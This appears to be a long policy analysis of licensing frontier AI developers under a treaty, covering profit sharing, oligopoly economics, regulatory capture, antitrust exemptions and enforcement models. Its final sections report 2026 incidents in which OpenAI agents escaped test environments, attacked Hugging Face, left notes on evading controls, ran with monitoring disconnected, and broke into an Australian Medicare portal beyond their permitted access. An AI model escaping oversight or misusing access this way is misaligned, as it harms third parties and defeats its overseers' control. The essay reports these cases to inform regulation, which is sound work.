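The treaty could reserve some licences for companies from regions that have no licence holders. Reserving licences makes sense only if their number is limited, but a limit would break the promise that any qualified company can have one. Foreign firms could also easily use the reserved places through local subsidiaries, as they have with the Seabed Authority's reserved areas. A genuinely local company would still need chips, money and engineers, and a regulator eager to fill a reserved place might overlook poor security.

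Reserving computing power would probably be more useful. Each licensee might have to make 1 per cent of its machines available to researchers and companies in countries without a frontier developer. A company with a million GPUs would have to provide 10,000, probably more than most countries have. The licensee would resist the cost, and its home state would control who could log in, so the objection to guaranteed access applies here too.

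Profit sharing avoids that problem, because money can cross borders when a model cannot. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one form of it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative advance in AI could explain them. Under their illustrative schedule, the share rises with profit, which they measure against the whole world's yearly output:

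| Part of the company's yearly profit | Share it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is roughly $110 trillion a year, so payments would begin at a profit of $110 billion. A company with a profit of $200 billion would give away 1 per cent of the $90 billion above that threshold, or $900 million, about 11 cents for each person on Earth. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe about $190 billion, or $23 a person. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and would have owed nothing.

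O'Keefe and colleagues meant the clause as a voluntary promise. They thought companies might sign early because they would gain goodwill immediately, while payment seemed remote. But that delay makes the clause a poor way to help today's have-nots, who might wait decades for money that never comes. If the windfall did come, the company would be one of the most powerful organisations in history and would have strong reasons to move its profits elsewhere or contest the debt.

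A treaty could make the payment compulsory by writing it into the licence. That would amount to an international tax, and the home state would want the same money. Industrial countries removed compulsory transfers of money and technology from the seabed treaty in 1994, when far less was at stake. *Position* calls for taxes on the use of AI that would benefit countries with and without computing power. Such a tax could raise money before any windfall, but a country whose people use little AI would collect little, and users there might pay much of the tax through higher prices.

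The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes spreading ownership of the companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggests that these companies work under rules set by their host government and that investors anywhere be free to buy their shares. He thinks this would be fairer to other countries than a secret national project, and easier to arrange than a new international laboratory because company law already exists. A licence could require each company to sell shares worldwide.

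But buying shares takes money. Görgen reports that Anthropic is seeking a valuation above $2 trillion as it prepares to sell shares to the public. At $2 trillion, a 1 per cent stake would cost $20 billion, more than Rwanda's economy produces in a year. Gulf states and rich individuals could easily buy such a stake. Worldwide shareholding might therefore narrow the gap between the United States and other wealthy places but widen the gap between investors and everyone else.

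A treaty could require licensees to give poorer countries free shares. At a valuation of $2 trillion, a tenth of Anthropic would be worth $200 billion, and its owners would be unlikely to give that up unless their government forced them to. American policy on ownership has also been moving the other way. Washington has told G42 and Core42 to become American companies if they want to keep their easy access to chips.

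Owning shares in a company also gives no right to use its product. If an Indian pension fund had owned part of Anthropic in June 2026, the Commerce Department would still have treated the fund as a foreign person, and the fund's staff could not have used Fable 5.

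## Whether company licences create an oligopoly

Selling shares in a licensed company around the world would change who receives its profits, but it would not give the company any more competitors. An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each can influence prices and terms. Critics who expect licensing to create one in AI rely on four claims:

1. Licences keep out companies that could otherwise afford to compete.
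2. Established companies shape the criteria to suit themselves.
3. With fewer rivals, the remaining companies charge more and gain political weight.
4. No remedy can restore competition without giving up the safety that licensing was meant to provide.

The first three could be true of a badly designed licensing scheme without ruling out a better one, but the fourth would count against licensing in any form.

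### A forecast from 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. The following month two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued against such proposals in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They predicted that licensing would hold back dangerous models for a few years at most and would concentrate the industry further, because only a handful of companies could build the best models.

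Narayanan and Kapoor based their first prediction on falling costs. Training an image-recognition system of a given quality became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, a fall of about 42 per cent a year. Training Falcon, then one of the best open language models, took 384 processors and 60 days. At the rental prices they cite, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, but they estimated less than $1 million because bulk buyers pay less.

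They were right that capable models would spread. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average since 2023. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a gap of about a year. Both estimates rely on benchmark scores, which can overstate the ability of models trained with the benchmarks in mind. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, so the gap may also have widened.

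But frontier models became more expensive to train, because the leading developers used cheaper computing to build much larger ones. The second prediction is therefore hard to test. No government has adopted the kind of licensing that Narayanan and Kapoor opposed, and the industry has concentrated anyway. In mid-2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms producing frontier systems. In a September 2026 commentary, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate and the others will struggle to catch up.

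Revenue is at least as concentrated. In December 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so its figures need some caution. Competition officials measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. These three shares alone give 2,770, and a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated under American merger guidelines.

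Menlo put the share of open-weight models at only 11 per cent. Models a few months behind evidently take little business from the leaders, although they give customers an alternative for any task that an older model can do. An oligopoly would therefore already exist if a licensing treaty were signed now, and the critics' first claim can only be about companies that might still break into it.

### What a licence adds to the cost of entry

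Suppose that a licence costs $50 million in tests, audits, security and legal fees, whatever the size of the model, and that a developer expects to earn 30 per cent more than it spends on training.

| | Small developer | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Licence | $50 million | $50 million |
| Licence as a share of the training cost | 250% | 5% |
| Profit before the licence | $6 million | $300 million |
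| Result after the licence | Loss of $44 million | Profit of $250 million |

On these assumptions, the licence eliminates the profit on any run that costs less than about $167 million. The expense would be minor for the frontier developer. If one company licence covered five large runs a year, its cost would fall to 1 per cent of the cost of each run.

The $50 million figure is invented, but licensing in other dangerous industries can cost far more. NuScale, an American reactor company, says preparing its application for approval of a small reactor design cost more than $500 million.

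Whether the small developer needs a licence depends on the threshold. On Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 28 million chip-hours, or $56 million at $2 an hour. The $20 million run would reach at most 3.6 × 10^25 operations. It would need a licence under ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 but not under a threshold of 10^26.

Waiting for a licence could cost a newcomer more than the licence itself. If a newcomer has bought $3 billion of chips with a useful life of five years, they would lose $300 million in value during a six-month review, six times the price of the licence. An established company can use its chips to serve existing customers while it waits, but a newcomer without customers would have to rent its chips out.

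There is good evidence that rules that require no licence can also hurt small firms in this way. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They tracked more than 27,000 leading websites' use of outside web technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, before and after enforcement began in May 2018. A week after enforcement began, the websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the relative concentration of the market rose by 17 per cent, with Google and Facebook gaining most.

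The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a larger effect on entry in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and halved the arrival of new ones.

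These studies support the first claim for markets with thousands of small sellers. Frontier AI has perhaps nine leading developers, and the cost of chips had excluded small firms before any rule did. A licence matters most to a company between the small firms and the leaders, with a few hundred million dollars and a cheaper method. DeepSeek seemed to be such a company when it surprised the industry in early 2025.

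### Who writes the criteria

Regulatory capture occurs when companies control the agency meant to regulate them. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. American aviation became the standard example. Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938 to license airlines, and the 16 large carriers already flying received permanent certificates. A Senate subcommittee later found that between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled domestic service and granted none.

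Supporters of AI licensing have known from the beginning that it could create an oligopoly. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, argued for binding safety standards and suggested licences as one way to enforce them. They also warned of regulatory capture and of rules that entrench the largest companies, and thought only the highest-risk AI activities would justify a licence.

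In June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) named five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how far AI may develop its own successors unaided, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, Altman told OpenAI's staff that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to create their planned standards body without relying on the US government to lead.

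Critics object to who wrote the proposal as much as to its content. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules (quoted in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express). Gomez would gain from weaker rules, just as Amodei might gain from stricter ones.

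The established companies do not all want the same thing. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill vetoed in 2024, while Anthropic gave a revised version cautious support. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly argued that regulation should exempt smaller companies that are not at the frontier. A company that wanted rules only to keep out rivals would probably not ask for that exemption, although it would lose little by asking because its strongest rivals are large.

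Examining each criterion is more useful than guessing at motives. A limit on how easily outsiders can steal a model directly addresses the danger. A requirement to show years of compliance mainly measures how old a company is. The proposal for outside evaluators is harder to judge. They would help officials verify what a company does, but few organisations can do the work. If a regulator recognised only two or three, and they were busy at OpenAI and Anthropic, a new applicant might wait a year.

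A ban on releasing the weights of frontier models would help the licensed companies most because, whatever its value for safety, it would remove the free alternative to their older products. Epoch AI's estimate implies that this alternative arrives within months. Officials should therefore treat a licensee's support for such a ban as weak evidence that it is needed, and look for tests by people with no financial stake in the result.

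Regulatory capture would look different from abroad, because under national licensing two governments that want their own companies to win would make most of the decisions. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Even a sensible American criterion would have trouble becoming a treaty standard if Anthropic had helped to write it.

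### Prices with three, five or ten licensees

In a standard economic model, companies sell the same product and compete by choosing how much to supply. Each company knows that selling more will lower the price on everything it already sells. A company with a larger market share loses more from the lower price, so a large seller holds back supply.

The amount it holds back depends on elasticity, the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. In the model's equilibrium, each company's mark-up, meaning the gap between price and the cost of serving one more customer as a share of the price, equals its market share divided by the elasticity. If N companies have identical costs, each has a share of 1/N, and so:

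mark-up = 1 / (N × elasticity)

With an elasticity of 2, and $1 as the cost of serving a customer, the results are as follows.

| Licensees | Mark-up as a share of price | Price | Yearly sales each company needs to pay for a $1 billion training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | $1.20 | $6 billion |
| 5 | 10% | $1.11 | $10 billion |
| 10 | 5% | $1.05 | $20 billion |

In the model, cutting the number of sellers from ten to three raises the price by 14 per cent, and customers buy about 23 per cent less. That is a real loss, but smaller than one might expect from an oligopoly. The model could understate the loss, because companies that sell distinct products, or whose customers find it hard to switch, can charge more than the formula allows, and three companies can collude more easily than ten. It could also overstate the loss, because rivals that compete directly on price with near-identical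 products can push the price close to cost even when there are only two of them. Nobody has a reliable figure for the elasticity of demand for frontier AI.

The last column shows the maximum number of companies that can survive without any help from a regulator. If every company must pay for a $1 billion training run each year, a market with sales of $18 billion supports three companies, one of $50 billion supports five, and one of $200 billion supports ten. A $50 million licence would raise the sales needed for five companies from $50 billion to $52.5 billion. Training costs are therefore the main barrier, and the licence changes the number of large competitors only slightly when any qualified company can get one.

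A limit on the number of licences is much more harmful. Suppose the market could support ten companies, each barely covering its training costs, but a treaty permits only three. The higher price reduces sales from $200 billion to about $175 billion, and each licensee makes about $8.7 billion a year after paying for its training run. No new company could enter and compete that profit away, so each licensee could rationally spend a large part of it on persuading officials never to issue a fourth licence.

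New York's taxi permits show how valuable a licence can become when the number is capped. The city limited the permits to roughly 13,000, and in 2014 some sold for more than $1 million each, although they gave only permission to operate a taxi. Owners lost most of that value when Uber began offering rides outside the cap.

A treaty might still limit the number of licences, either because governments want to restrict the total amount of frontier training or because inspectors can cover only a few companies. It could restrict training without capping licences by limiting the computing power each company may use. It could ease the shortage of inspectors by charging licensees for inspection and hiring more inspectors as more companies apply.

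Foreign customers would have less protection against high prices than domestic ones. The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 lets American companies form export associations that competition law would otherwise restrict, as long as they do not harm competition at home. The act covers goods but not services, so it may not apply to selling access to AI, but the attitude behind it is common. A government that gains tax revenue and influence from an export has little reason to make it cheaper for people elsewhere.

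The critics' worry about political weight has more to do with the companies' size than with how many there are. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, while OpenAI's Greg Brockman had helped fund Leading the Future, which opposes strict state laws. Even without licences, these companies already spend heavily on opposing sides of elections. A capped scheme would give them a shared interest in protecting the cap. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a few widely used models would greatly influence what people may say to a chatbot and what opinions they hear from it, and that licensed companies could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders.

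### Whether fewer developers would be safer

Some supporters of licensing expect it to reduce competition and consider this an advantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much care to take, and less careful teams work faster. The chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Adding teams can raise the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill in determining who wins.

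Inspection is also easier with few companies. If every developer needed a resident team of ten evaluators, five developers would need 50 people and 50 developers would need 500, and there may not be 500 people outside the companies with the necessary training.

But in the same model, the danger also increases when teams know more about one another's progress, so a regulator that published detailed inspection results might make the race worse. Two evenly matched companies can also race very hard. In July 2026, when OpenAI had only a handful of close rivals, about 1,200 of its agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to improve their scores. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that say they want to slow down but fear that their competitors won't.

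With only a few developers, more people would also depend on each one. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that when thousands of applications use the same model, attackers can exploit one weakness in all of them. Security specialists have long dealt with this problem in widely used operating systems.

Having fewer developers would therefore help mainly if a regulator used the smaller number to supervise each one properly and impose the same limits on all. If a treaty only reduced the number of companies, those remaining would have the same reasons to hurry and more money to spend on development.

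### The antitrust exemption of 2026

Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, but competition law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids rivals to agree to restrict output. In mid-2026, when Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a promise to slow AI development as an agreement to limit output or innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the legal risk of joint research, offers only partial protection.

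In September Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this was legally difficult and needed government support, and he asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In October Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This is much broader than a waiver for conversations, which would let companies compare dangers, because an agreed limit on progress would also determine when they released their next products.

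A more modest version was already before Congress. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

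Officials of both parties doubted that the companies needed an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal view: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him, his predecessor Lina Khan, and Jonathan Kanter, a former antitrust chief at the Justice Department. Khan thinks existing law is sufficient, and Kanter says legitimate safety work needs no exemption. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also said his company could discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without a waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies share Ferguson's worry that incumbents would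 become entrenched.

The doubters have a strong case on sharing warnings. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law, and a description of a dangerous flaw in a model is much the same kind of information. The agencies could issue similar guidance for AI or review a proposed arrangement in advance. This guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, however, and the 2014 statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or training budgets.

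Lawyers disagree about a joint slowdown by AI laboratories. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe promotes competition and raises output in the end. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories have described their plan badly, since economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He thinks they should agree on safety procedures and let any delay result from those. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports both views and describes a European case in which carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. A shared safety standard could likewise become a limit that companies agree not to exceed.

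Licensing can avoid this problem, because a company that obeys a training limit set by law or licence needs no agreement with its rivals. The November version of Amodei's plan moves in this direction by putting the speed limits into legislation. Regulators would still have to prevent companies from writing the limit themselves, and antitrust law would be little help. The US Supreme Court held in 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid companies to lobby together for a law, even if their aim is to damage a competitor.

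Legal or not, a limit on frontier training restricts the supply of new models. Existing developers gain if newcomers face the same limit before they have a product to sell. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and described the request for an exemption as a pretext for a cartel. That reading is harsh, because the companies asked openly and their critics include employees who want a much longer pause. An exemption would still need a fixed end date and a public record of what the companies discussed, because companies with good motives in 2026 could behave badly later.

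### Remedies and their cost in safety

The simplest remedy is a high threshold. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Act deals with transparency, audits and incident reports, not licences, but a treaty could apply the same kind of threshold to licensing, and the small developer in the first example would then pay nothing.

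Such a threshold becomes easier to reach as computing gets cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that critics of SB 1047 expected its compute threshold to cover a growing number of ordinary models for this reason, and that legislators responded by adding a minimum cost of $100 million. Without a change like this, regulators with few experts would spread their attention over companies that pose little danger, and burden those companies for no benefit.

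Raising the threshold each year also has a drawback. If training costs for a given capability fall by 42 per cent a year, as they did in image recognition, a model that costs $1 billion in 2026 would cost about $67 million in 2031. If a model of that capability is dangerous enough to need a licence now, it would presumably still be dangerous in 2031, when many more companies could afford to train one. A threshold that had risen with the frontier would exempt all of them. Critics are right that safety and competition conflict in this case. They conflict much less if the main danger comes from systems more capable than any that exist, or if society learns to defend itself against older models.

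A competition review would not reduce safety. Before each decision, the licensing body or a separate authority could check whether a criterion excludes qualified applicants, and it could refuse to let one licensee buy another. It could also publish its reasons and pay for evaluators to assess newcomers, which would cover part of the $50 million. Under a treaty, it would be hard to find someone to conduct the review, because there is no world competition authority. Governments dropped competition policy from the World Trade Organization's negotiations in 2004. The EU can act against foreign companies that harm competition in its own market, but a small country has little leverage over an American supplier it cannot do without.

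A scheme that caps the number of licences can still make room for a newcomer. When Britain auctioned five licences for third-generation mobile networks in 2000, it reserved the one with the most radio spectrum for a company without an existing British network. That licence became the basis of the operator Three. The licences cost billions of pounds, however, so only rich outsiders could compete for the reserved place.

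Expiry dates would let regulators drop licensees that had become careless and reconsider old criteria. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Representative Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act, which would require AI companies to get a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Ten years is a long time in an industry where xAI and DeepSeek were founded in 2023. Renewing licences every two or three years would keep the criteria closer to the technology, but frequent applications would add a fixed cost that large companies can bear more easily than small ones.

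Jayapal's framework includes stronger measures against concentration. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, so Google would have to separate its data centres from its models. Companies could not hold stakes in one another or share executives, and regulators could order a dominant company to split up. However, the framework does not exempt small companies. Companies worth less than $1 billion would need a charter from a new federal authority, and larger ones would need the approval of Congress. Start-ups could therefore face the barrier that critics of licensing fear, and the biggest companies could end up lobbying Congress for approval. The proposal does not yet define an AI company, so it is hard to say how many companies it would cover.

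Governments could also fund a public laboratory to compete with the licensees, training its own models and charging only what they cost to run. Even if it were slightly behind the frontier, it would limit what licensed companies could charge for ordinary uses, and it would train evaluators independent of those companies. But it would need more than $1 billion a year just to stay close to the frontier, and its own government would be tempted to go easy on it when it applied for a licence. An international laboratory would depend on governments that could withdraw promised funding, as the seabed treaty's members did with its public mining company.

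## Whether a powerful company's licence could be withdrawn

Regulators routinely withdraw licences from restaurants and lorry drivers, but withdrawing one from a frontier AI developer could be harder. The company may be worth more than a trillion dollars, banks and government offices may rely on its products, and its own government may regard it as a national asset. If regulators are unwilling to withdraw its licence, the company can ignore the conditions attached to it.

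### Five steps, four forms of licence

Someone has to detect that the company has broken the terms of its licence, and a body with authority has to confirm the breach. The licensor then decides whether to suspend or cancel the licence. The home state and any country that hosts the company's data centres make the company stop. If the home state refuses, other states have to respond.

| Step | Direct licence | Sponsored licence | National licence under treaty rules | Certification of states |
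|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | International inspectors | International inspectors and the sponsor | The national regulator | International auditors, who examine the government |
| Finding of breach | The international body, with appeal to a tribunal | The same, though the sponsor can reach its own view | The regulator, with appeal to national courts | The international body, about the state |
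| Decision | The body suspends or cancels the licence | The same, or the sponsor ends its backing | The regulator suspends or cancels the licence | The body withdraws the state's certificate |
| Execution | The home state and the hosts of data centres | The sponsor and the hosts of data centres | The government that granted the licence | Other states, through their trade rules |
| Response to a refusal | Claims and sanctions against the home state | Claims against the sponsor for poor supervision | Complaints, then sanctions | Trade restrictions, which already apply |

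Detection is easiest for forbidden training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a single run can be spread across many small sites. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras. The operator would keep records of what the chips did and show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. For example, 10,000 chips provide about 7.3 million chip-hours a month. If the operator can account for 7 million, the missing 300,000 would cover about a tenth of a run of 10^25 operations on Nvidia H100s. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained hours over many months and sites.

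Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the technical methods they describe need years more research. Physical inspections, interviews and protection for whistleblowers could start sooner. Only interviews and whistleblowers would help much against a company that trained its model legally and then tested it carelessly.

Finding a company in breach takes time, and the company will contest the finding. Two seabed contractors obtained court orders against the International Seabed Authority while its inquiry was under way. A training run can finish in a few months, so an order to stop would have to take effect before the company's appeal ended.

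Under national licensing, the government that gains most from the company also decides whether to withdraw its licence. Under certification, the international body can only punish the whole country. It would have to restrict five leading American developers because of a fault at one of them, and it would probably hesitate.

In all four forms, only a government can physically stop the work. Some researchers want to change this by having the parties hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Finke (2026) describes this idea in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* but assumes for his own analysis that no such system exists. No government has agreed to such a system.

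### When a home state would enforce

Suppose the licensor has decided against a company and the home state must choose whether to carry out the decision. Let V be what the company's continued work is worth to the home state. Let S be the loss that other states threaten if it refuses, and p the chance that they carry out the threat. The home state enforces when

p × S > V

Suppose the home state gains $50 billion (V) by letting the company keep operating and would lose $80 billion (S) if the threat against it were carried out. The threat works only if the probability that it is carried out (p) exceeds 50/80, or 0.625. At even odds the expected loss is only $40 billion, so the home state lets the company keep operating. If S is below $50 billion, the threat fails even if it is certain to be carried out.

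In practice several governments would make threats of different sizes:

| Who threatens | Loss threatened | Chance of carrying it out | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 40 | 0.7 | 28 |
| Britain and Japan | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Others | 15 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Total | 80 | | 46.5 |

The total is just under 50. If the chance that the EU acts rose from 0.7 to 0.8, the expected loss would be 50.5 and the home state would enforce.

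Before anyone has noticed a breach, the home state can also hope that nobody will. The chance of punishment is then the chance of detection, times the chance of a finding of breach, times the chance that other states act. For the product to reach 0.625, each of the three would have to be about 0.855. If verification caught four violations in five and the other two chances were also 0.8, the product would be only about 0.51.

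V is easy to overestimate. If OpenAI lost its licence, many of its customers would move to Anthropic or Google, and Washington would keep much of the tax revenue and influence. If 35 of the 50 moved to other American companies, V would be 15 and p would have to exceed only 0.19. This is an advantage of licensing companies, because a treaty that ranked states would have to threaten the whole American industry, which has no domestic substitute. The advantage shrinks as the number of licensees falls, so a limit on licences would make each one harder to withdraw.

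The home state also bears some of the danger. The US Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 without any threat from a foreign government. Officials thought the models endangered American security, which made V negative in their view.

Rivalry between home states raises V. Finke estimates the American lead over China at about seven months, so a four-month halt to all American frontier work would use up more than half of it unless Chinese companies stopped too.

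Nobody can measure these quantities well, and governments don't decide by arithmetic alone. A president might refuse a foreign demand simply because it is foreign. Carrying out a threat also harms the government that makes it. If the EU would lose 30 by excluding a company and gain only 20 from stopping it, the home state has good reason to expect a bluff.

### Two break-ins in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Neither the United States nor Australia had a licensing scheme covering the tests in which this happened.

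| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11 to 13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| When OpenAI knew | After 16 July | By 12 August |
| When OpenAI and the victim made contact | About 20 July | 10 September |
| Public announcement | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | The Australian prime minister on 24 September |

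The dates of the Hugging Face attack come mainly from a Reuters investigation, which Republic World reprinted as *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*. According to its sources, an agent tried to leave its isolated test environment around 9 July. OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had published an account of the attack, and by then someone had alerted the FBI. The sources also described warning signs. An agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's controls, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not name them.

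OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities about the attack (Business Standard, *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*). In August, 15 state attorneys general instructed the company to preserve its records, including the agent's notes (Stan (2026), *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko (2026), *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). These steps could lead to lawsuits or new laws, but none required OpenAI to stop testing.

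In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found the incident nearly eight weeks later, when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs. It took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and staff there looked at the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived, according to emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

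The email came 83 days after the break-in, and OpenAI was unaware of the problem for most of that time. The Australian government had not noticed either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why its systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

Albanese complained to Sam Altman, and the government began a forensic investigation and a review. Ministers called the impact minor because the agent had seen aggregate statistics and file names, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patient records. It was less clear whether anyone had committed a crime. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and in September the deputy prime minister said the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way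 too long'*. By November, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no current law, but also that the federal police had not investigated, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The Australian government then accepted all 18 recommendations of its review on 10 November. It plans a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. It will also consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The legislation is due in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone (The Standard's *Australia to mandate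 AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

### What a licensing body could have done

A licence that required companies to report within 72 hours of discovery would have brought Australia's warning forward from 10 September to about 15 August. It would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI found out, unless it had also required live monitoring of the agents' external connections, with evaluators on site to check that the monitoring was switched on.

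The Hugging Face case gives more support for licensing. When the company announced on 16 July that an AI agent system had attacked it, a licensing body could have asked every licensee the same day whether any of its tests might be responsible. With about nine leading developers in the world, this would take a morning. And if the notes and disconnected monitors were real, a duty to report such signs could have given the body grounds to stop the cybersecurity tests before 9 July. This is the best argument for licensing from the two cases, though it relies on company staff recognising the signs and reporting them.

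The body would then have needed to identify a licence term that OpenAI had broken. Both incidents happened in internal tests, so a licence limited to large training runs or public releases would not have covered them. ControlAI's rule against systems that can escape their designated environment would have applied to the Hugging Face incident. It applies less clearly to the Medicare agent, which had permission to use the internet and misused that access.

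Cancelling the whole licence over the Medicare files would have been out of proportion, and a regulator with no smaller penalty might have done nothing. A regulator with smaller penalties could have banned tests of agents without safeguards until the company fixed its controls. The home state might lose 1 from such a ban, rather than 50, so against a threat of 80 it would enforce the ban if p were above 0.0125. Small, early penalties are far more believable than cancelling the licence, and a treaty could provide a scale of them.

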